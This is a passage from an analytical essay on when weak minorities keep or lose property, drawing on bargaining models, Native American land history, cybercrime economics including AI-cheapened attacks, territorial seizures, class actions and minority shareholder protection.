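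Powell worked out when this problem leads a declining side to attack first. If both sides care enough about the future, it fights whenever

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*

where *D* is the coming fall in its chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of everything, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. A group whose chances are about to drop from 50% to 20% would rather fight now. One that expects a drop to 30% would not. Powell emphasizes large, rapid shifts, but the dissertation *Commitment and conflict* shows that relatively slow, persistent ones can also cause preventive war.

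A group that declines gradually may never find a good moment to fight. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which the stronger side makes a demand in every round, and the weaker side must accept it or go to war. Land is a source of strength in the model, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

Suppose the weaker side holds 30% of a territory and its chance of winning a war always equals its share of the land. War would cost it a tenth of the whole territory's value, and it values each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's. The stronger side's best demand is one percentage point of the territory each year. Giving up that point is exactly as good for the weaker side as fighting, so it gives way each time. After twenty years it holds 10%, and its chance of winning no longer outweighs the cost of war, so the stronger side takes the rest in the twenty-first year.

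Nobody in this example makes a mistake, breaks an agreement or fires a shot. The group would have done better with a binding promise to stop at 25%, but only an outside party with enough power could enforce it. Powell notes that the pattern can break down when a concession would transfer something of great military value, such as a mountain pass. The weaker side may then fight because the concession would take away too much of its strength at once.

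### Treaties and battles in North America

The new United States treated native nations with some caution because they could fight. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that war on behalf of a few intruding settlers would cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes". He thought sending soldiers against the intruders would be fairer and cheaper. A 1790 law had already invalidated private purchases of native land made without a public treaty. Over the next eighty years, the settler population grew more than tenfold, to 38 million, and native nations lost most of their land.

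Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why people who could gain by settling peacefully turned increasingly to war. They compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time in *Raid or Trade?*. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, according to a *New York Times* column by John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article dates the end of the more peaceful period to about 1830, slightly earlier.

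Tierney attributes much of this to the standing army that the government established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, so buying it was often more attractive. Afterward, they could lobby Washington to have the army seize it for them. Officers also benefited from fighting because battles brought promotion.

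If this is right, native nations could have become more vulnerable without losing any strength. A war might cost the country as much as Jefferson feared, but the people who wanted the land would bear only a small part of that cost. In the condition *q* × *G* > *C*, *C* is therefore the cost to whoever decides.

The counts need careful reading, however. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented paying for agreements that only the Senate had approved, so the absence of later treaties is weak evidence of how anyone preferred to settle disputes. A treaty also doesn't show that a nation's land was safe, because many treaties transferred land to the United States, some through free exchange and others through surrender under threat. The bargaining model predicts such surrenders, because a group can lose more and more without a battle as its chance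 of winning falls.

### Force and the price of land

Treaty prices are better evidence than the number of treaties, because a seller who could refuse would not usually accept much less than the land was worth. In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis at Montana State University, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its superior military strength to reduce what it paid for native land. It acquired land mainly by purchase early in the nineteenth century, and later by force. Terry Anderson chaired Wood's thesis committee, so the thesis isn't entirely independent support for Anderson's work with McChesney.

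The wording of agreements supports the same conclusion. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analyzed treaties and other instruments that transferred native land between 1784 and 1911, and found that their language became harsher over the nineteenth century.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to dividing the history into trading and raiding. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the native group chooses how strongly to resist. The settlers then offer to buy the land, and a refusal leads to war. The settlers use violence early because it lets them pay less later. This violence includes threats and disruptive settlement, which could spread disease or drive away the animals that people hunted. A peaceful sale may therefore follow a long campaign to make refusal unbearable.

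They also found that when supporters make it easier for the group to resist, settlers use less violence and pay more for the land. So a shrinking group doesn't have to become helpless, since supporters can give it power it lacks.

Between 1790 and 1871, native land was more likely to pass to the United States in a given decade if a neighboring county had even a sparse settler population. This was true after allowing for the number of settlers already in the county itself. Together with the harsher terms, the pattern suggests that native nations couldn't use the extra demand to get a better bargain, although more settlers could in principle have helped native sellers by raising the value of their land.

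California is an especially clear case of the strong not keeping a promise. In 1851, more than 100 native nations signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties, partly because the reservations contained mineral land, and the Senate refused to ratify them. The nations lost the land anyway and received no compensation. One of the senators, John Weller, said that the whole army could not keep miners out once digging on the reservations became profitable.

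### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

These histories are hard to reconcile with Assadi's expectation that the strong will respect the property of the weak for fear of setting a precedent. The Cherokee are the hardest case. They had productive farms, a written constitution and courts, and they defended their land through the American legal system. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Three years later, a minority of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the land, over the objections of the nation's government. The army then forced most of the nation west, and thousands died.

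One way to defend Assadi's theory is to call the removal irrational. The United States destroyed a productive society, spent heavily to do it, and showed that its courts couldn't protect property that many voters wanted. If the country as a whole lost by this, the case shows that the strong make mistakes, and perhaps smarter agents would make fewer.

But Cherokee removal was not obviously a mistake for the people who pushed for it, because even a rational group may take property if others pay the cost. Prospectors had found gold on Cherokee land, and Georgia distributed the land to its own citizens by lottery. The federal government paid for the removal, so Georgians got the benefits while other Americans shared the cost. White landowners elsewhere had little reason to think that they would be next.

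Tasmania had no such shared legal system. British settlers arrived in 1803, and within about thirty years violence and disease had reduced an Aboriginal population of several thousand to a few hundred. The colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island. A defender of Assadi could treat this as exceptional because the Tasmanians were few, had been isolated for thousands of years, faced settlers with far more advanced technology, and had no rival power to turn to for help.

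Those features make Tasmania a poor guide to most relations between majorities and minorities, but a better one to the situation that pessimists about AI fear, in which the technological gap is at least as large and humans have no outside ally. Assadi's proposal to bring AIs into the existing property system gradually is partly meant to avoid such a meeting of strangers, but the Cherokee case suggests that sharing a legal system may not be enough.

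### Telling loss of power from other causes

Native nations lost power while other things were changing, and any of these changes could have caused them to lose land. Settlers wanted the land more, the army made it easier for them to seize, and the courts narrowed native nations' rights to it. In 1823 the Supreme Court decided that native nations had a right to occupy their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased.

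Comparing places can help separate the effect of a group's power from the effect of its land's value. By 1838, the government was urging native communities in Michigan to move west. Only 651 of about 8,000 people went, and in 1850 about 6,000 still lived in Michigan on reservations or on land they had bought. They had no obvious military advantage over the Cherokee, so they probably kept their place because settlers wanted Michigan's land less than Georgia's, given its quality and climate. If so, weak owners can keep a holding that few others want, as the optimists claim.

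Prices could provide another test. If only demand changed, sellers should have received more for their land as its resale value rose. If sellers were losing power, their price should have fallen as a fraction of the resale value. Low prices alone wouldn't show a loss of power, because the federal government was the only lawful buyer, and a single buyer can pay less without threatening anyone. But that had been true since the 1790s, so it can't easily explain a later decline in the fraction sellers received.

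Isolating the army's effect would require comparing districts with similar land and settler numbers, some with soldiers nearby and some without. The figures for neighboring counties can't isolate it because settlers brought both a demand for land and the men to fight for it.

A sudden loss of allies is also informative because it changes a group's power without changing its land. In 1763 France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi, and many native nations lost their main counterweight to Britain. The British Crown then declared the country west of the Alleghenies native territory and banned private purchases there, although a simple theory of power would predict an immediate loss of land. Native forces had captured several British forts that summer, so they could still make war very expensive without France.

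The Mi'kmaq of what is now Nova Scotia come closest to being a group whose share of the population shrank while little else changed. French settlers, the Acadians, lived beside them on mostly peaceful terms for more than a century. The Acadian population grew from about 400 in 1671 to more than 10,000 in 1755, so the Mi'kmaq share became much smaller. But the Acadians had no dependable army behind them, because France and Britain kept fighting over the colony, and settlers who attacked the Mi'kmaq would have had to face the consequences themselves. They also farmed diked and drained tidal marshes, which left most of the hunting grounds alone. The peace could therefore owe as much to the settlers wanting different land as to the danger of a war. It ended for the Acadians in 1755, when Britain, which did have an army, began deporting them and took their farms.

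## The cost of taking many small holdings, and of defending them

Taking property requires work even when nobody resists. Britain needed ships, soldiers and several years to remove the Acadians, few of whom could fight back. A taker who wants many small holdings may have to repeat some of that work for each one, so a helpless owner can be safe because the holding is worth less than the effort of taking it.

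### The arithmetic of many targets

Suppose there are *N* holdings, each worth *s* to the taker. Each attempt costs *u* and succeeds with probability *q*. Before the first attempt, the taker also has to spend *F* on setting up, for example by hiring staff or writing software. Taking pays when

*N*(*qs* − *u*) > *F*

A taker that spends 1 on each attempt to take a holding worth 10, and succeeds half the time, gains 4 per attempt on average. With a set-up cost of 1,000, it must target more than 250 holdings to expect a profit. If each attempt costs 6 instead, it loses 1 per attempt on average, so more targets increase the loss.

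If the holdings shrink to a tenth of their size and each attempt still costs 1, the taker would lose 0.5 on each and leave them alone. But if the cost also falls to a tenth, the taker gains 0.4 on each and makes an overall profit if it targets more than 2,500 holdings. The cost per target therefore protects small holdings, and their size only determines how low that cost must fall before someone takes them.

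Whether wealth is held in one place also matters. The table shows 1,000,000 units divided in three ways, assuming that half of all attempts succeed and that setting up costs 10,000.

| How the wealth is divided | Taker's expected profit if each attempt costs 5 | Taker's expected profit if each attempt costs 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One holding of 1,000,000 | 489,995 | about 490,000 |
| 1,000 holdings of 1,000 | 485,000 | 489,950 |
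| 1,000,000 holdings of 1 | a loss of 4,510,000 | 440,000 |

If each attempt to take a holding costs 5, a million poor owners are safe, but one rich owner who owns as much as all of them combined isn't. If each attempt costs 0.05, the poor owners together can expect to lose as much as the rich one.

However, a single large holding is easier to guard. Suppose guards costing 10,000 would cut the chance of a successful theft from 50% to 1%. The rich owner can deter the thief for 1% of the holding, because the expected takings would no longer cover the thief's costs. None of the poor owners could afford those guards alone. They need a cheap way to slow a thief down, such as a lock that costs 0.01 and adds 0.5 to the thief's costs. People who put their savings in a bank accept that the pooled money is a more tempting target because the bank has a better vault.

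Growth in the rest of the economy can raise or lower the cost of taking each holding. Suppose collecting a holding worth 10 takes an hour of someone's work. If the hourly wage rises from 1 to 20 as the economy grows, the holding is no longer worth collecting, and its owner has become safer as its share of the total fell. But if growth also brings a machine that does the work for 0.1, the holding is worth collecting again. Some takings need no work at each holding, as when a government prints money and lowers the value of every banknote.

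### Grain and tubers

Farming provides a way to test whether takers respond to the value of what people own or to the difficulty of collecting it. Cereals ripen together, so farmers must harvest them quickly and store them. Grain is dry, keeps for months and is worth carrying a long way. A tax collector or a bandit who arrives after the harvest can take it from the barn. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until the family wants to eat it. It is heavy with water and rots within days of being dug up.

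Imagine two equally weak villages, each with 500 households that hold surplus food worth 20 per household. If the first village grows grain, which costs 2 per household to collect, a ruler would gain 9,000 by taking the surplus. If the second grows roots, which cost 25 per household to dig up and haul away before they spoil, the ruler would lose 2,500.

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The origin of the state*, argue that an elite arose because people came to depend on cereals, which others could easily take. The usual theory of how states began is instead that farming made land more productive, and the surplus food supported an elite who lived on taxes. Mayshar et al. tested their argument with several data sets covering thousands of years. A replication study, also called *The Origin of the State*, lists their three main claims: growing cereals caused societies to become more hierarchical,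 more productive land had no similar effect, and societies that lived on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as those that didn't farm.

If they are right, a surplus alone didn't attract rulers. The evidence is limited here because regions that suit cereals differ from regions that suit tubers in many other ways, and hierarchy is only an indirect sign of how much farmers lost. Still, it compares small holders who differed mainly in how easily someone could carry off their food, which is close to comparing a low *u* with a high one.

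Farmers could also choose what to grow. In their 2015 column *Cereals, appropriability, and hierarchy*, Mayshar, Moav and colleagues argued that states developed only where cereals were sufficiently more productive than roots and tubers. Suppose a field can yield 100 in grain or 90 in tubers, and a ruler takes 20 of the grain but none of the tubers. The farmer keeps more by growing tubers. If the field would yield only 70 in tubers, grain is better even after the tax. Small owners can therefore protect themselves by holding wealth in a form that is hard to collect, but they usually give something up to do so.

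According to the same column, cereals were easier for both elites and robbers to take. A ruler who plans to return every harvest has a reason to keep robbers away and leave the farmers enough seed for next year. So growing grain may have made a partial loss almost certain but a total loss less likely.

### Why most people online escape most attacks

In 2010 nearly two billion people used the internet and many of them took few precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an economic explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). He separated attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that need some effort for each victim. Junk email is the standard example of the first kind. *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on a talk by Herley,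 explained that once a criminal has the equipment, sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million.

An attacker who works on victims one at a time reaches far fewer of them, and needs each to be worth more than average. Because wealth is concentrated, most people have less than the average, so this attacker ignores them. Herley concluded that "most users never experience most attacks".

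His argument supports the optimists only when a criminal must spend a day on each victim, because having little to steal is then a good defense. It gives no protection against a criminal who sends the same message to everybody.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft paper, shows how an attack can work and still be unprofitable. Some people secure a bank account with their dog's name, so a thief who knew the name could occasionally get in. But learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thief could steal. If each name cost $5 to find and one in a thousand opened a $2,000 account, the thief would spend $5 million to steal $2 million.

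Thieves also waste effort on people who yield nothing. Suppose a swindler spends $5 worth of time on everyone who answers a message, and each person taken in pays $100. The swindler makes $5 per reply if one in ten pays, but loses $4 per reply if only one in a hundred does. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) showed that as good victims become rarer, the fraction of them that a swindler can profitably attack drops sharply. He explained that the emails are so implausible because a ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone except the people most likely to pay, which saves the swindler from long conversations with the rest.

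A small owner can hide among people who aren't worth robbing. This protection disappears if the taker can easily find out who owns what. A public land register or a leaked customer list reduces the work of finding targets, even if it makes no single theft easier.

Herley was explaining a known gap between how many people could be harmed and how many were, not measuring what criminals spend. Banks and email companies stop a good deal of fraud or repay the victims, which would be another reason few people are harmed.

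### When the cost per target falls

Studying victims one at a time was always the expensive part, but language models can now do much of it. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predicted how this would change cybercrime. They start from nearly the same formula as above: a criminal's profit is the gain per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and learning to use it.

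Under this formula, people who use unpopular software have been fairly safe. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose each victim is worth $1 to a criminal. If the popular program costs $1 million to break into, the criminal makes $9 million. If the unpopular one costs $50,000, the criminal would lose $40,000, so they don't try. Once an AI can do the job for $5,000, the criminal would make $5,000, and the unpopular program's users lose their protection.

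A high cost per target, *u*, thus protects owners who each have little, while a high set-up cost, *F*, protects groups with few members, because a thief has few victims to spread it over. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to lower both costs, so that criminals could attack many people and still tailor each attack to its victim.

Researchers searched about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, for sensitive details. Older software could search them all for $1.50, or one cent per employee. The cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, but one of them found roughly twice as many passwords with fewer false alarms. At those prices, the extra spending was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A thief can also tolerate such a model's mistakes, because if a tenth of attempts fail when the model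 produces false information, the thief loses only a tenth of the takings.

Carlini and colleagues thought that some of these attacks were still too expensive to carry out widely in 2025, and expected falling prices to change that. In September 2026, criminals had apparently not yet begun carrying them out in large numbers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

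*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agency thought attackers could now work more quickly, cheaply and persistently, though the weaknesses they used were not new. One criminal gave an AI only rudimentary instructions to attack a healthcare organization in Argentina, and it had found a way in after 90 minutes. Johnson concludes that money and resources no longer meaningfully limit whom attackers choose to target. If so, *u* is now close to zero for this kind of taking, and hardly anyone has too little to be worth robbing.

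The agency's warning concerns organizations in many sectors, so it is better evidence that attacks have become cheap than it is for the formula's prediction that criminals will move on to smaller victims. The lack of a rise in September suggests that criminals take time to adopt an attack after it becomes affordable.

Cheap attacks don't necessarily lead to heavy losses, because losses also depend on *q*. The agency's officials believe that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they have seen. But good practice costs money, and part of that cost is the same for a firm of five people as for a firm of five thousand. If a competent security specialist costs $100,000 a year, that is $20 per employee at the large firm and $20,000 per employee at the small one. Small owners do best when somebody else supplies the defense for everyone at once, as a software company does when it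 fixes a flaw on all its customers' machines. David Chismon, one of those officials, had warned in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could.

### Losses too small to fight over

Suppose that fighting to keep or recover a holding worth *s* costs *f* and works with probability *p*. An owner who thinks only of the money fights when *ps* > *f*, that is, when *s* > *f*/*p*. Leaving set-up costs aside, the taker is interested when *s* > *u*/*q*.

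Suppose taking a holding costs 1 and always works if the owner doesn't fight, while fighting costs the owner 100 and saves the holding half the time. Owners of holdings worth between 1 and 200 are then in the greatest danger, because their holdings are worth taking but not worth defending. A holding worth less than 1 isn't worth taking, and above 200 the taker has to expect a fight.

Both limits can move. Automation lowers the bottom one by reducing the cost of taking. If taking costs 0.01, a holding worth 0.5 is no longer safe. The top one rises if other people's growing wealth drives up the price of lawyers or weapons. An owner with a holding of 300 would fight when fighting costs 100. If the cost rises to 200, only a holding of at least 400 is worth defending, so the owner gives up even though the holding is still worth 300.

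The political scientist Dan Altman has studied takings of this kind between states. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Altman imagines an armed robber who meets a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot him and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack to get it back. Altman calls the last method a fait accompli. It only works for limited gains, because a victim who is about to lose everything will probably fight. In his 2017 article *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, Altman argued that states mainly take territory from one another by grabbing it, without first making the demand that bargaining models describe.

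Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982, led to a war. If a government faced those odds each time, and a war meant losing the island, the seizure would be worth the risk whenever the island's value exceeded about 3% of the government's other losses in a war. The odds of war are probably higher for an average island, because governments choose islands they think nobody will fight for.

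Conquest as a whole has changed in the same direction. According to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020), states that wanted territory before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and seizures of such places haven't declined. Attempts to conquer whole states have become rare, though Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a major exception.

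In 2022, The Economist used Altman's data and found that violent bids for territory had fallen from about one a year to almost none, excluding small islands and unpopulated areas. Apart from Ukraine, fewer than 100,000 people had come under a new ruler through conquest in the previous forty years, compared with about 1% of the world's population in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. The seizures that still happen do so partly because they affect very few people.

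### What the bystanders defend

Altman and The Economist disagree about the reason for the decline. The Economist partly credits a shared rule against conquest. Its best example is Kuwait, where a coalition of 35 states drove out the Iraqi army after Iraq annexed the country in 1990. Altman thinks most of the evidence that such a rule suppressed conquest fails when tested on better data. In his view, states have learned to avoid actions likely to start a war, but they still change borders when they think they can do it quietly.

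The small seizures support Altman's view, because a rule that protected territory of any size should have made them rarer too. He also found that in a century no third party had fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. At least for small losses, this is hard to reconcile with Grace's theory that the weak are safe because bystanders commit themselves to taking the victim's side.

But other countries defended Kuwait even though it was small and weak. Its oil gave them a selfish reason to do so. Liechtenstein and Nauru offer no such reason and have no armies, yet they are still independent. States that leave a neighbor's barren island undefended in a dispute may react differently when a whole country disappears, even a tiny one, perhaps because everyone can recognize that as a serious breach. If so, a minority is safer when others see its property as a single whole, such as a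 country or a reservation, than when they see it as separate plots.

Each island was also a small part of what its owner had, so the owner could accept losing it. A group that lives entirely on one small holding can't do that. Altman's evidence therefore fits best where someone takes a minority's land in pieces, each too small to be worth a fight.

An owner can make a small holding dangerous to take without being able to defend it. Altman recommends tripwires, forces that are too small to stop an attack but make it hard for the attacker to avoid a war. The troops that America, Britain and France kept in West Berlin during the Cold War could never have held the city, but attacking it would have meant killing them. A tripwire works only if someone powerful backs it, and Altman warns that placing one can provoke a crisis.

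An owner with many holdings may also fight for one of them at a loss to discourage attempts on the others. A landlord with a thousand apartments may spend $500 to recover $30 from a tenant if the other tenants are watching. An owner with only one apartment has no others to protect, and so lacks this reason to fight.

### Land worth nothing to the country that takes it

The condition *qs* > *u* assumes that takers want the holding for what it is worth. This is hard to believe for some of the places that states have fought over since 1945, because they are worth so little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither the land's resources nor its inhabitants' ethnic ties can explain most of these seizures. They think officers often seize a small area to get noticed, hoping for promotion or political office. This happens more in countries where the army has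 political power. They tested the idea with a statistical analysis of territorial disputes between 1965 and 2000.

Suppose an island is worth 1 to a country, and seizing it brings a 3% chance of a war that would cost the country 100. Seizing the island would lose the country 2 on average, so the country should leave it alone. But a general who expects a promotion worth 5, and who would bear a hundredth of the cost of a war, gains almost 5 by seizing it. The general's reward doesn't depend on the size of the island, so a smaller island would be no safer.

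The Cherokee removal also benefited the people who pushed for it. A holding's negligible size may deter someone who wants it for its value, but not someone who wants to impress others by taking it.

Such gambles can also go wrong. *Dan Altman* (2026), in which Dartmouth College's Dickey Center announces Altman's book *Taking Territory*, describes a collection of 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Many wars since 1945 began when an attacker seized territory and expected the victim to accept it.

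### Claims too small to sue over

Courts are supposed to spare owners from having to fight, but using a court is expensive too. In *Carnegie v. Household International* (2004), a federal appeals court in Chicago considered a lawsuit on behalf of up to 17 million people who had borrowed against their expected tax refunds. They accused the lender and a tax-preparation company of cheating them, and the defendants wanted to stop them from suing as a group. Judge Richard Posner replied that without a group lawsuit, none of the borrowers would sue separately, since "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

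If each borrower had lost $30, the total would have been $510 million. A company that takes a little from each of millions of people can thus keep a fortune without any single victim having a reason to object. The class action, in which one lawsuit settles everybody's claim, is the main American remedy. It gives the victims the taker's advantage of scale. If *N* people each have a claim worth *s*, the case succeeds with probability *p*, reaching each member costs *w* and running the case costs *K*, suing pays when

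*N*(*ps* − *w*) > *K*

If each claim is worth $30, the chance of winning is even, reaching each member costs $2 and the case costs $5 million, the lawsuit needs about 385,000 members to break even. Seventeen million are more than enough. A minority of 200 people with the same claims would expect to recover $2,600 after the cost of reaching them, so no lawyer working for a share of the winnings would take the case. Class actions help small owners when there are many of them, but a small group with small holdings needs a charity, a public prosecutor or someone else willing to sue at a loss.

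The members also depend on lawyers they didn't choose and have no reason to watch. Two years earlier, in the same dispute, the appeals court had overturned a $25 million settlement, worth about $1.50 per borrower, because the trial judge hadn't looked closely enough at whether the lawyers had settled the claims for too little.

A strong party may be able to remove the remedy in advance. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones that the company had advertised as free. Their contract required each customer to take any dispute to a private arbitrator alone. The Supreme Court ruled that California couldn't refuse to enforce such a term. Companies could then use their contracts to make customers once again pursue claims of about $30 alone.

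### Which cost matters more

A small holding may survive because it is too much trouble to take, but it may also be lost because it is too much trouble to defend. Finding out which difficulty decides more cases would require seeing one change while the other stayed the same.

AI is lowering the cost of committing fraud and intrusion for reasons unrelated to how much a victim owns. If takers' costs have been protecting small owners, losses should now rise faster among small firms and poor households than among large and rich ones. The figures would have to include failed attempts, because if attempts on small owners rise but their losses don't, their defenses must be working. If losses rise equally at every size, the cost per target probably wasn't protecting small owners.

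Contracts like the one in *Concepcion* make it harder for customers to sue, but no easier for companies to overcharge them by $30. One could compare overcharges at companies that adopted these contracts with those at similar companies that didn't. If the difficulty of suing matters most, small overcharges should increase after a company adopts the contract. Very large ones should increase much less, since a customer who has lost $100,000 will pursue the claim alone.

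Altman's data record islands that states tried to seize. Estimating what protects an island would also require data on islands that nobody tried to seize, including their garrisons, populations and value. Most undefended islands may have been left alone because no neighbor wanted them. Storms offer a cleaner comparison because they can remove an island's defenders without making it more valuable. Altman warns that China could occupy islands in the South China Sea when storms force rival garrisons to leave temporarily. A run of seizures after storms would suggest that the garrisons had been preventing them.

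Any such study will tend to miss the smallest losses. Someone who wouldn't sue over $30 probably won't report losing it either, so police and court records make small owners look safer than they are. Bank records, or surveys that ask a random sample of people what they have lost, would give a more accurate count.

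## Minority shareholders and small co-owners

Small shareholders' losses are easier to study than unreported thefts because companies record who owns every share and large ones publish accounts. Rules protecting shareholders also vary by country. A controlling shareholder can seldom seize other people's shares outright, but it can take money out of the company before paying dividends.

### Taking from the common pot

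La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues (2002), in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, modeled this kind of taking. A controller owns a fraction α of a company and diverts a fraction *s* of the profit to itself, for example through a huge salary or by having the company buy overpriced supplies from another firm it owns. It then pays out the rest as dividends. Diversion wastes a fraction *c* of the profit on lawyers, intermediary companies and legal risk. This waste grows with *s* and with *k*, which measures how well the law protects shareholders. As a fraction of the profit, the controller ends up with

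α(1 − *s*) + *s* − *c*(*k*, *s*)

A controller that owns a share α of the company gains most by diverting money until diverting one more dollar would cost it 1 − α dollars. With a 90% stake, it gains only ten cents from each dollar it diverts, because it would have received the other ninety cents as dividends anyway.

With a quadratic cost, *c* = ½*ks*², the controller diverts

*s* = (1 − α) / *k*

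This is 0.5/*k* if it owns half the company and 0.1/*k* if it owns 90%.

Let *k* be 5 and the profit $100 million. A controller who owns half diverts 10%, so the outsiders get $45 million instead of $50 million. The controller gets $45 million in dividends and $10 million by diversion, less $2.5 million in waste. That leaves it with $52.5 million, which is $2.5 million more than if it had diverted nothing. A controller who owns 90% diverts only 2%, so the outsiders get $9.8 million instead of $10 million. If this controller diverted 10%, it would end up with $88.5 million, less than the $90 million it would get by diverting nothing.

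Outsiders whose stake is a fifth as large therefore lose a fifth as large a percentage of their income. The controller takes less from a small minority because most of what it diverts is already its own, not because it has enough, is busy elsewhere or cares about the outsiders. Better law also reduces diversion. Doubling *k* to 10 halves it, as does halving the outsiders' stake.

But an investor's risk depends on the combined stake of all the outsiders. An investor with 0.01% of a company loses the same percentage as one with 20%, if the controller is the same. Suppose an investor owns 4% of a company and the controller owns 60%. With *k* still at 5, the controller diverts 8%. The company then doubles its number of shares, selling the new ones at a fair price, and the investor's share falls to 2%. If the controller buys all the new shares, it owns 80% and diverts 4%. If other outsiders buy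 them, the controller owns only 30%, and it diverts 14% if it can still run the company. The investor's stake halves in both cases, but the investor is safer in the first and more exposed in the second.

The model also assumes that the controller can't take money from the minority alone. If it could, for example by forcing the minority to sell at a low price, every dollar it took would be a dollar gained, and it would have no reason to treat a small minority better than a large one.

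### What investors pay for shares

La Porta and colleagues tested the model on 539 large firms in 27 wealthy economies, each with a shareholder who controlled more than 10% of the votes. They couldn't observe diversion, so they looked at how highly investors valued each firm, since investors should pay less for shares if they expect the controller to divert profits. Their measure was Tobin's *q*, roughly the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

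The typical *q* was 1.37 in countries with English common law, which tends to protect outside shareholders better, and 1.20 in countries with civil law. After allowing for sales growth and the controller's stake, the difference was 0.28. The controller's stake mattered much less. A rise from 20% to 30% was associated with an increase in *q* of 0.026 in civil-law countries and 0.016 in common-law countries, which La Porta and colleagues call a small effect. At that rate, even a rise from 0 to 100% in a civil-law country would add only 0.26, slightly less than the 0.28 difference between the legal systems.

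These results only moderately support the view that rules matter more than size. Common-law countries differ from others in many ways besides how they treat shareholders. The estimated effect of the stake was only weakly significant. Controllers may also keep larger stakes in firms they expect to do well, which would produce the same pattern without any change in diversion.

A controller's share of the votes can also exceed its share of the profits. Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002), in *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, give the example of a family that owns 11% of firm A, which owns 21% of firm B. They count the family as controlling 11% of firm B's votes, the smaller of the two stakes, but the family receives only about 2% of firm B's profits. If the family runs firm B, about 98 cents of every dollar it diverts comes from other shareholders.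 With *k* at 5, it would divert nearly 20% of firm B's profit.

Claessens and colleagues studied 1,301 companies in eight East Asian economies in 1996, comparing each company's market value with the book value of its assets. When the largest shareholder's share of the profits was one standard deviation higher, this ratio was about 6.4% higher than average. When the gap between that shareholder's share of the votes and share of the profits was one standard deviation larger, the ratio was about 5.3% lower. This discount was clearest in family-controlled companies. It wasn't significant where the controller was a bank or company with scattered shareholders, perhaps because the managers of such companies have fewer ways to divert money to themselves.

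This excess resembles the gap between power and holdings in Powell's model of war, since the outsiders in firm B own nearly all the profits but can't outvote the family.

However, companies were worth most when the largest shareholder had 51% to 55% of the profits, and less when it had more. A simple version of the diversion model would predict that outsiders value their shares most when they own almost none of the company. Something else must reduce the value of shares in a company when one shareholder owns almost all of it, possibly the difficulty of selling them.

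### Buying out the last few percent

Threshold rules can reverse the advantage of being a small minority. Under these rules, an owner gains or loses a protection when its share crosses a set level. In Britain, for example, shareholders with more than 25% of the votes can block a change to a company's constitution, so a shareholder who falls from 26% to 24% loses this veto.

Many countries also let a controlling shareholder force the last few shareholders to sell. Without this power, the company would have to keep holding meetings for a handful of outsiders and perhaps maintain a stock market listing. A few owners could also refuse a takeover that nearly everyone else wants, in the hope of getting a higher price.

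In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 lets a takeover bidder compel the remaining shareholders to sell once it has acquired 90% of the shares it offered to buy and 90% of the votes attached to them. The bidder normally pays them the price that the others accepted. In Germany, a shareholder with shares making up at least 95% of a company's capital, however it acquired them, can have the shareholders' meeting transfer the rest to it for "appropriate" cash compensation.

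The British rule protects the minority better than its lower threshold (90%, against 95% in Germany) suggests. A bidder that already owns 60% of a British company must persuade the holders of 36 of the remaining 40 percentage points to sell, bringing its stake to 96%. Most of the outsiders must therefore have found the price acceptable. In Germany, a controller can reach 95% without any outsider accepting the price it later pays for the last 5%.

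*Re Bugle Press* (1961), a British case, shows why it matters whose acceptance of a takeover offer counts. Two shareholders who owned 90% of a company wanted to get rid of a third, who owned 10%. They set up a new company to offer to buy all the shares, accepted the offer for their own, and then tried to force the third man to sell on the ground that 90% had agreed. The Court of Appeal refused to let them. Under the modern rule, the 90% is calculated without the shares that the bidder and its associates already hold.

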